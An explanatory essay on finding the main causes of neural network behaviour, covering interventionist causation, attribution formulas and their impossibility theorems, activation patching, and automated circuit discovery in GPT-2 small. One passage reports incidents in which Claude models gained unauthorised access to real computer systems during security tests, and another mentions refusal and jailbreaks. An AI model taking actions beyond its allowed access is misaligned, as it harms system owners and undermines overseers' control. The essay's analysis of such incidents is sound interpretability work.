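# Finding the main causes of a neural network's behaviour: general procedures and case studies

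## What it means to find the main causes of a network's output

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Finding the main causes of a network's behaviour means identifying the few things that enter its computation and would change the result most if they were changed. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have many methods for this. They disagree about whether one fixed method could work for any network and any behaviour, or whether each behaviour needs its own investigation.

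### Inputs, weights and activations

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or numerical codes for the pieces of a text. It works in layers. Each unit (or neuron) in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with these activations, and so on until the last layer gives the output, which is a score for each label for an image classifier, or a probability for each possible next piece of text for a language model.

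Training sets the weights by running the network on a very large number of examples and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights are fixed, and only the activations differ from one input to the next.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation exactly for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will, but still does not understand the weather. They argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*,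 make a similar point about formulas. One could in principle write out a whole language model as a single function (the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights), but the formula would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context because it would not show which numbers matter.

A "variable" here is anything about the network or its input that can take different values, such as a word in the prompt, one neuron's activation, a direction in the space of activations, or a concept like politeness.

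### Causes as interventions

Most of the field has borrowed its notion of cause from philosophy. Under this notion, X causes Y if intervening to change X, then letting the rest of the computation run, changes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* states the general version: "C causes E" is true if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of its values.

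That definition depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions. The intervention alone must determine X's value, overriding whatever normally sets it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when swallowing a pill helps a patient through the placebo effect even though the drug inside does nothing. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route. And it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y. Medical researchers need randomised trials to get near these conditions, whereas an interpretability researcher can pause the run, overwrite one activation and let the run continue. This works for inputs and activations, but it is much less clear which numbers to overwrite to intervene on a concept such as politeness.

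The definition also gives the size of an effect. In a stated background, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is the value of Y when X is set to x minus its value when X is set to x′. The background must be stated because, in any system where influences don't simply add up, the effect of X depends on the rest of the system. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to networks. One chooses a measure of the output, a part of the network and a replacement value for that part, then subtracts the measure after the replacement from the measure before it.

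Observing a network gives weaker evidence about causes than intervening on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations in one layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes, the researcher has shown that the activations affect refusal for the prompts and replacement values tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals). A further question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt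 that it wrongly complied with. Applying the answer to other prompts requires a further model of how the network works.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network shows why even a perfect experimenter can get stuck. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 0 when the sum of the inputs is negative, equals the sum when it is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. When both inputs are 1, the first hidden unit has activation 2, the second has activation 1, and the output is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an example of this kind to argue against methods that perturb one input at a time. Here "removing" an input means setting it to 0.

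| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two-input network, removing either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both makes it disappear. A test that removes one input at a time therefore finds no cause. Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. If either had held back, the bottle would still have broken. Redundancy is common in trained networks, and Mueller warns that single ablations (removals of one part at a time) probably miss a good deal because of it. Mueller also concedes that parts with the same effect usually add to one another, so that each leaves some trace, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated strict, simultaneous overdetermination in a large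 language model. The two-input network is therefore an extreme case, but it is useful because we can see everything in it.

The interventionist definition can handle this case if we combine interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that geneticists do this routinely. If a second gene takes over whenever the first stops working, they inactivate the second and then vary the first. Similarly, if we set x₂ to 0 and then change x₁ from 1 to 0, the output drops from 1 to 0. Changing x₁ therefore affects the output only when x₂ is 0, and by symmetry changing x₂ affects it only when x₁ is 0.

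*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) formalizes this kind of analysis. An analyst lists the "suspects", the variables that might affect the outcome, and the "witnesses", the context variables that may keep their actual values during a test. A necessity test gives the suspects different values, while a sufficiency test sets them to their actual values. In the small network, neither input is necessary while the other stays at 1. Each is sufficient, since the output remains 1 when that input is 1 and the other is 0. The two inputs taken together are both necessary and sufficient.

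The table above records everything the network does when each input is either 0 or 1, and someone who knew it by heart still could not say which input was the main cause. More experiments would not help. The question has a gap in it, the "compared with what?", and a person has to fill the gap before the table can supply an answer. (Attribution formulas, which give each input a number for its share of the output, fill it by rule, and the next section looks at how.)

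### Four choices that the question leaves open

The comparison is one of four things that need settling before "the dominant cause" picks anything out. The same network can illustrate them all.

The main causes of an output depend on which behaviour is studied and how it is measured, even when the network stays the same. Suppose the inputs x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 give an output of 1. Removing x₁ lowers the output to 0.3, and removing x₂ lowers it to 0.8, so x₁ matters more if the measure is the size of the output. But suppose the measure is whether the output stays above the threshold for a "yes" decision. With a threshold of 0.5, only removing x₁ changes the answer. With a threshold of 0.9, removing either input alone changes it, and with a threshold of 0.2, removing one input is never enough.

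The result also depends on which variables are the candidates. Suppose both inputs are back at 1 and the candidates are the two hidden units instead of the inputs. Setting the first unit to 0 changes the output from 1 to −1, and setting the second to 0 changes it from 1 to 2. The candidates can now be ranked, since the first unit has the larger effect, and we can see that the first raises the output while the second lowers it. If the only candidate is the sum x₁ + x₂, setting it to 0 changes the output to 0, and the question of which input deserves the credit doesn't arise. For a large model, the options range from single neurons and whole layers to combinations of activations that no single unit corresponds to. Mueller and colleagues devote much of their survey to the advantages and drawbacks of each.

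The comparison depends on both the replacement value and what is left unchanged. The table used 0 as the replacement. If x₁ is replaced with −1 instead and x₂ stays at 1, the sum falls to 0 and so does the output, whereas replacing x₁ alone with 0 had no effect. Whether −1 is a sensible value depends on what the inputs represent. The method of Shrikumar and colleagues compares each input with a reference that the user picks, and they advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits they chose all zeros, because the background of those images is blank. For DNA sequences they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence itself.

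The main cause also depends on the range of inputs. Suppose x₁ varies between 0 and 0.9 and x₂ only between 0 and 0.1. The sum never passes 1, so the output equals the sum, and x₁ accounts for nearly all of the variation. Over that range, x₁ is the dominant cause by any reasonable standard. If both inputs are always at least 1, removing just one of them never changes the output. Hooke's law has a similar limit, since it gives the correct force in a spring only until the spring is stretched too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that a causal claim can be true over one range of interventions and false outside it.

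Once these four choices are made, a dominant cause is one of the few variables whose change accounts for most of the change in the output, over the stated range of inputs and interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar list. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, and proposes that researchers declare which causal questions the explanation must answer, how often each question comes up, what form the explanation may take, and how to score its errors. Joshi and colleagues add a requirement that the four choices do not cover, which is that researchers should also state which rival explanations the evidence cannot tell apart.

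### What would count as a general procedure

A general procedure is a fixed set of rules that finds the main causes of any behaviour in any network, without requiring new judgement in each case. People who argue about whether one exists often mean different things by the term, so it helps to distinguish three senses that differ in strength.

A *fully automatic* procedure needs only the network and a description of the behaviour, and determines the variables, the comparison and the measure itself. A procedure *with supplied choices* needs a person to specify those three things first, then runs without further help. *Rules of thumb* require more human work still. They cover what to try and in what order, but the investigator has to form the hypotheses and interpret the results.

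If someone supplies the choices, a crude general procedure exists in principle. When there are finitely many candidates and each has one replacement value, one can run the network on every combination and apply the measure to the results. This takes four runs for the two-input network but 2³⁰⁰ for 300 candidate parts, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a language model has far more than 300 parts. Mueller therefore rules out exhaustive search, even with fast approximations, and suggests greedy searches and more varied interventions. When the choices are supplied, then, the dispute is largely about shortcuts and how often they go wrong. The dispute about a fully automatic procedure is deeper, because it concerns whether the choices have right answers that a network and a behaviour could determine.

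Defenders of attribution hold that one formula can score the inputs of any network. Researchers who ablate and replace internal parts hold that a systematic search can find the parts that produce a behaviour. Others hope to get the variables for an explanation from the network itself, by decomposing its activations into the units it has learned to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this hope a philosophical basis by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Philosophical critics reply that the right variables depend on what the explanation is for, and mathematical critics add that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Advocates of case studies think researchers do better to start from one concrete problem and use whatever solves it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced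 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved towards this approach and away from complete reverse-engineering. They offer a good example of a rule of thumb, which is to begin with the simplest methods and add complexity only when those fail. A more recent suggestion is that AI agents could carry out the case studies, so that researchers could get the necessary judgement on demand by running an agent.

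Knowing the main causes of a model's output matters first of all to people who have to predict what the model will do. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request is responding to the request's harmfulness or to its mention of a particular demographic group. In a test set, the harmful prompts may be the same ones that mention the group. A model that responds to the mention will refuse harmless questions about the group and may comply with harmful questions that leave it out.

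It also matters for people who have to explain what a model has already done. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, long aimed its interpretability research at decomposing networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards present-day safety work, including a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis of misconduct, which often means finding which factors in the context drove a model's decision. For example, in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment. It also identifies two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions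 in pursuit of a narrow task. A different test setup would have kept the models off the internet, and a model with different dispositions might have left the systems alone even with internet access, so both are causes by the interventionist definition. Which one an investigator reports as the main cause depends on whether the candidate variables included the test environment, the model's dispositions, or both.

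## The view that one formula can score every input

Attribution scores each input by its share in an output. The strongest argument for it starts from properties that any fair division of credit should have, rather than from experiments. Its defenders prove that only one formula has all of these properties, then apply that formula to any network. If the argument works, the main causes among the inputs are the ones with the largest scores.

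Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for this view in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) after failing to find an empirical test they trusted. One common test alters the top-scoring pixels of an image and measures how far the network's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. When a result looked odd, they could not tell whether the altered image, the network or the attribution method had caused it. So they turned to axioms from the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a shared project.

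### Three formulas

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output F changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay put:

gradientᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, computed at the actual input x

The gradient can miss an input's effect because it depends only on how f behaves near x. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x, the only input, from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. The two-input network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has the same problem. At (1, 1) the slopes of the two hidden units cancel, so both gradients are 0.

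Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets past the flat region by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α), where the sum of the inputs is 2α. The slope in either input is 1 until the sum reaches 1 halfway along the line, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5, and each input scores 0.5. For a large network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points.

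The Shapley value comes from game theory. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, notes how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all n! possible orders:

Shapleyᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [F just after switching i − F just before switching i]

The small network's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is again 0.5. SHAP, a widely used set of tools for explaining models, approximates this average because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

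### The axioms

Most of the uniqueness proofs draw on a short list of properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference the method has to explain.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output scores 0.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values both in x and in x′, they get equal scores.
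- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

The gradient fails completeness on the small network, because its two scores are both 0 and should sum to 1. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, fails implementation invariance. Whether that is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. Someone interested in how a network computes its output, and not just in which inputs affect it, might well want different scores for two networks that work differently inside.

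Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and a form of linearity. His proof concerns games in which each player is either in or out. Applied to a network, the Shapley value therefore uses only inputs in which every entry has either its actual or its baseline value. Integrated gradients uses points along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the two methods can satisfy similar-sounding axioms and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The output stays at 0 unless both entries have their actual values, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

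The uniqueness proof for integrated gradients needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the axioms allow only methods that add up gradients along some path from x′ to x, and that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. But *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) pointed out that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave correct versions of the proof in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. One version covers methods that follow a single path on which no input moves backwards. Among these, only the straight-line method respects symmetry and gives scores that don't depend on the choice of units. They also prove versions that replace the single-path condition with other axioms.

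The theorems are sound, but there are several reasonable lists of axioms, and they do not all lead to the same formula. The strongest argument for the approach is perhaps its range. Sundararajan and colleagues applied one formula to image classifiers, a translation system, a question classifier and networks that predict the activity of molecules. In the question classifier, they found that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. In one of the chemistry networks, several atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in the network's design. The formula included nothing about chemistry, but a person had to notice that the identical scores were strange and look for the reason.

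### The baseline

All of these scores depend on x′. The table gives the scores for the small network at (1, 1) with three different baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients (x₁, x₂) | Shapley values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change and x₂ changes only within the flat region, so there is no change in output to attribute. With the baseline (−1, 0), the output rises during the middle third of the line. Integrated gradients gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂ because x₁ moves twice as far. The Shapley value gives x₁ all the credit because the output jumps to 1 when x₁ switches, whichever input switches first.

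Each formula satisfies its axioms in every row. None of the axioms determines which baseline x′ to use. Completeness, for example, requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′) for whatever x′ the user has picked. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero and the input carries no signal. The near-zero rule excludes (1, 0) but not (−1, 0). For images they used a black picture, and acknowledged that random noise would also qualify. For text they used a list of zeros, which does not correspond to any text.

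Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common answers: replacing the input with a fixed value, averaging over values drawn from a reference set, or averaging over the values it tends to take given the remaining inputs. The two averages agree in general only when the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. In the previous section's terms, attribution is therefore a general procedure with supplied choices.

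### Tests on trained networks

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by its score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

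Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients fell between the two. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random. Adebayo and colleagues trace the visible outline to the formula itself, which multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible whatever the network does.

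These results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed the test along with the plain gradient, and both highlighted the right object. The original checks give good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but they are a weaker way to sort good methods from bad ones.

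Other researchers have run several methods on the same model and compared the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, did this with six methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, 86% of the responses showed that people either settled a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle it.

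The problem persists in language models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that methods give inconsistent scores to the words of the same text in the same model, and argues that a preference for certain words or positions can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. If a method gives a high score to "the", the model may be relying on that word, or the method may tend to give such words high scores. A related family of methods scores training examples instead of inputs. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 of these methods for language models and found high agreement among methods built on the same idea and consistently lower agreement between methods built on different ones.

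Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the two formulas divide the credit by different rules. The statement "the attribution method found that bankruptcy was the main cause" is therefore an incomplete report.

### Inputs that act together

A single score per input also hides interactions between inputs. When each input of the small network is 0 or 1, the output equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Each input contributes 1 by itself, and the pair contributes −1 because the inputs are redundant. The Shapley value splits that −1 equally, so each input scores 0.5, and these scores don't show the redundancy.

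Such combinations are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which don't show that the positive meaning comes from the two words together. SPEX blanks out many different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words. With n words there are 2ⁿ possible terms, but nearly all of them are close to zero. To find the large ones, SPEX uses a technique from error-correcting codes to choose which sets of words to blank out. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. When words are blanked out at random, SPEX predicts the model's output up to 20% better than single-word scores do.

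The method needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too, and that decision trees can learn this pattern from few examples. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set in the two tasks where they checked. They also note that SHAP scores had an R² below zero on tasks of this kind, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of SHAP, since Shapley values divide up one particular difference and were not designed to predict the output for every set of blanks. But a user who reads them as a summary of how the model responds to its input will be misled.

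In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" separately. SPEX identified a combination of four words, made up of both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had over-learned the original puzzle. The combination is a more useful lead than two separate words, but they did not test it by changing the four words.

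Both methods assume that most combinations don't matter, and Kang and colleagues say SPEX can fail when this assumption is false. Both also use a blank to represent a missing word, so they have a baseline, as other methods do. The experiments measured faithfulness on fairly small models, with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### A theorem about what the scores leave out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can learn about a model from the scores alone. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. ("Linear" here requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.)

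Suppose a user wants to know how a small change in input j would affect the output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might ask whether a higher income would help. The user has two hypotheses, say that the output rises with j and that it falls, and uses some rule to pick one after seeing only the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the rule is right when each hypothesis holds, taking the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, while always choosing the first hypothesis gives 100% and 0%. They prove that for a complete and linear method the two rates never add up to more than 100%, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

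Two functions of one input are enough to see why:

A(z) = max(z, 1 − z)  and  B(z) = min(1 + z, 2 − z)

With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, both functions equal 1 at both points, so completeness requires a score of 0 for each, even though A rises and B falls near z = 1. The general proof works the same way. Completeness determines the score from the outputs at x and at the baseline, so one can choose any behaviour near x and then bend the function further away until its value at the baseline produces any desired score. With more inputs, the proof uses a model that depends only on input j. The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of models to be rich enough to contain such bent functions, as networks with ReLU units are.

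The plain gradient, which failed completeness, distinguishes A from B because the slopes at z = 1 are 1 and −1. For questions about small changes, the defect that led Sundararajan and colleagues to reject the gradient is also an advantage on the small network. At (1, 1), no small change to either input affects the output, so the gradient of 0 is correct, whereas a user who sees scores of 0.5 and 0.5 might expect an effect.

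A worst case over all possible models may not be typical of the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed close to chance. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people want to know about a single pixel.

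The theorem limits how much anyone can infer about changes near x from SHAP or integrated gradients scores. Later papers sometimes cite it for something else. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take it to show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but both of these methods satisfy completeness and linearity.

### Rankings that change with retraining

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) criticises the common practice of choosing a model for its accuracy and reporting its SHAP values without checking whether another equally accurate model would yield a different explanation for the same decision. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) formalise this concern as a theorem about collinear inputs, which carry overlapping information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit application.

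The theorem shows that no ranking of inputs by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs are collinear. A faithful ranking follows the scores of the model it explains. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce. A complete ranking places one input above the other in every pair, and the term does not refer here to scores adding up. The theorem assumes that for any two collinear inputs, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so the ranking is not faithful to the model that scores them the other way round.

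The argument depends on this assumption, which Caraker and colleagues defend by symmetry. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, swapping them in any trained model gives an equally accurate model with their importances exchanged. For example, if x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the data, a network that computed ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ − 1) would give the same outputs as the small network, and all the credit would go to x₁. Real inputs are rarely so evenly matched, so how often rankings flip has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

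### How defenders reply

Sarpong and Commey answer the critics with a narrower claim. They hold that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because the methods start from different assumptions. They say researchers should report those assumptions along with the scores, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. This makes attribution much easier to defend, but it gives up the idea that the axioms determine which method is correct.

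One can also narrow the question by giving up scores. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines an explanation as a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output in every context the user wants to consider, and that also plays a part in causing it. If the inputs of the small network can only be 0 or 1, "x₁ = 1" explains the output of 1 by itself, and so does "x₂ = 1", which shows that the two inputs are redundant. If both inputs can also be −1, only the pair guarantees the output. The range of contexts plays much the same role as the baseline did, but the user has to state it openly.

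Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, one can change the watermark many times and see whether the output changes. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method suits a few suspected features rather than a whole image. The procedure is general, but it only tests whether the output depends on a feature that someone already suspects.

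Caraker and colleagues propose stabilising the rankings by averaging the scores over many separately trained models. With 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of rankings flip, and inputs that are interchangeable in the data come out tied. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, which is what a lender wants if the model will be retrained regularly. For a large language model, this method would mean paying for 25 training runs. The average would also be the wrong quantity for an investigator who has to explain what one deployed network did. That investigator can drop the requirement that rankings be stable across models, which removes the contradiction, because the ranking then only has to follow the scores of a single network.

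## The view that causes can be found by testing the network's parts

Attribution scores don't show what happens between the input and the output. Anyone with a network's weights can investigate this by overwriting the activation of one internal part at a time and watching the output. Many interpretability researchers hope to find the main causes of any behaviour in this way. These experiments measure what each part does, so they need no axioms about how to divide credit, and a computer can repeat them for every part without task-specific knowledge. If a few parts can sustain the behaviour with everything else disabled, and the behaviour breaks down without them, researchers have good reason to consider them its main causes. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit.

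### What the researcher replaces and measures

To test one part, the researcher runs the network twice, once normally and once overwriting the part's activation and letting the later layers recompute. The part's effect is the difference in the chosen measure between the two runs. For language models, the measure is usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right next word minus its score for a particular wrong one.

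Methods differ mainly in the value they substitute for a part's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Activation patching uses the value the part takes in a run on another input, usually one that differs from the first only in the respect under study. Optimal ablation uses a constant optimised to harm performance as little as possible. Later layers may depend on a part's typical value, so zeroing it can damage the output even if the part carries no relevant information. Mean ablation avoids this but may insert a value that no input produces, which is the usual argument for patching.

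The two-input network shows how much the replacement matters. When both inputs are 1, its hidden units have activations 2 and 1, and the output, the first activation minus the second, is 1. The units' average activations over the four binary inputs are 1 and 0.25.

| Replacement value | Output after replacing the first unit | Output after replacing the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 2 |
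| Average over the four inputs | 0 | 1.75 |
| Value from the run on (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

With zero ablation, the first unit's effect is twice the size of the second's (2 against −1). With mean ablation, the effects are 1 and −0.75, and with the patch from (0, 1) they are 1 and −1, which are equal in size. The results in every row are correct, and they differ because each replacement measures the effect of a different change.

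### A circuit found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which is in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Like most language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer. Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary units called an MLP. Every part adds its output to a running total that all later parts can use.

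Each test sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model must supply the other name. The model preferred the right name, here Mary, in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using a technique they called path patching, they replaced each head's contribution along chosen routes through the network with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Three heads that strongly raised the score of the right name turned out to copy names from the sentence to the output, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers and found heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Another round of patching led to heads that detect the repetition. Together,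 these heads find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. If the model relies on repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. In passages with this change, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the original passages.

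Wang and colleagues report gaps in their explanation. They left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is removed. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. The two did when the heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

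### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps in this kind of work. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure. They decide how finely to divide the network. Then they patch repeatedly until they have removed everything unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC:

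1. Start with the whole network as a graph of parts and connections, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the parts from the output back towards the input. For each connection into a part, replace what the connection carries with its value from a contrasting prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move away from the full model's. If the increase is less than τ, remove the connection for good.
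4. Return whatever remains.

One test case was a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. It handles sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had also identified, and it recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

In other cases the results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC tended to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer, such as two in the indirect-object circuit. In one task, even the order in which it tested connections affected the result. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it performed poorly with patched activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when activations were replaced with zeros. A person also had to supply the first two steps, so in the terms of the opening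 section ACDC is a procedure with supplied choices.

ACDC also needs a run for each connection it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a part with activation h, a prompt x and a contrasting prompt x′, the estimated effect on the measure m is

(h(x) − h(x′)) · ∂m/∂h

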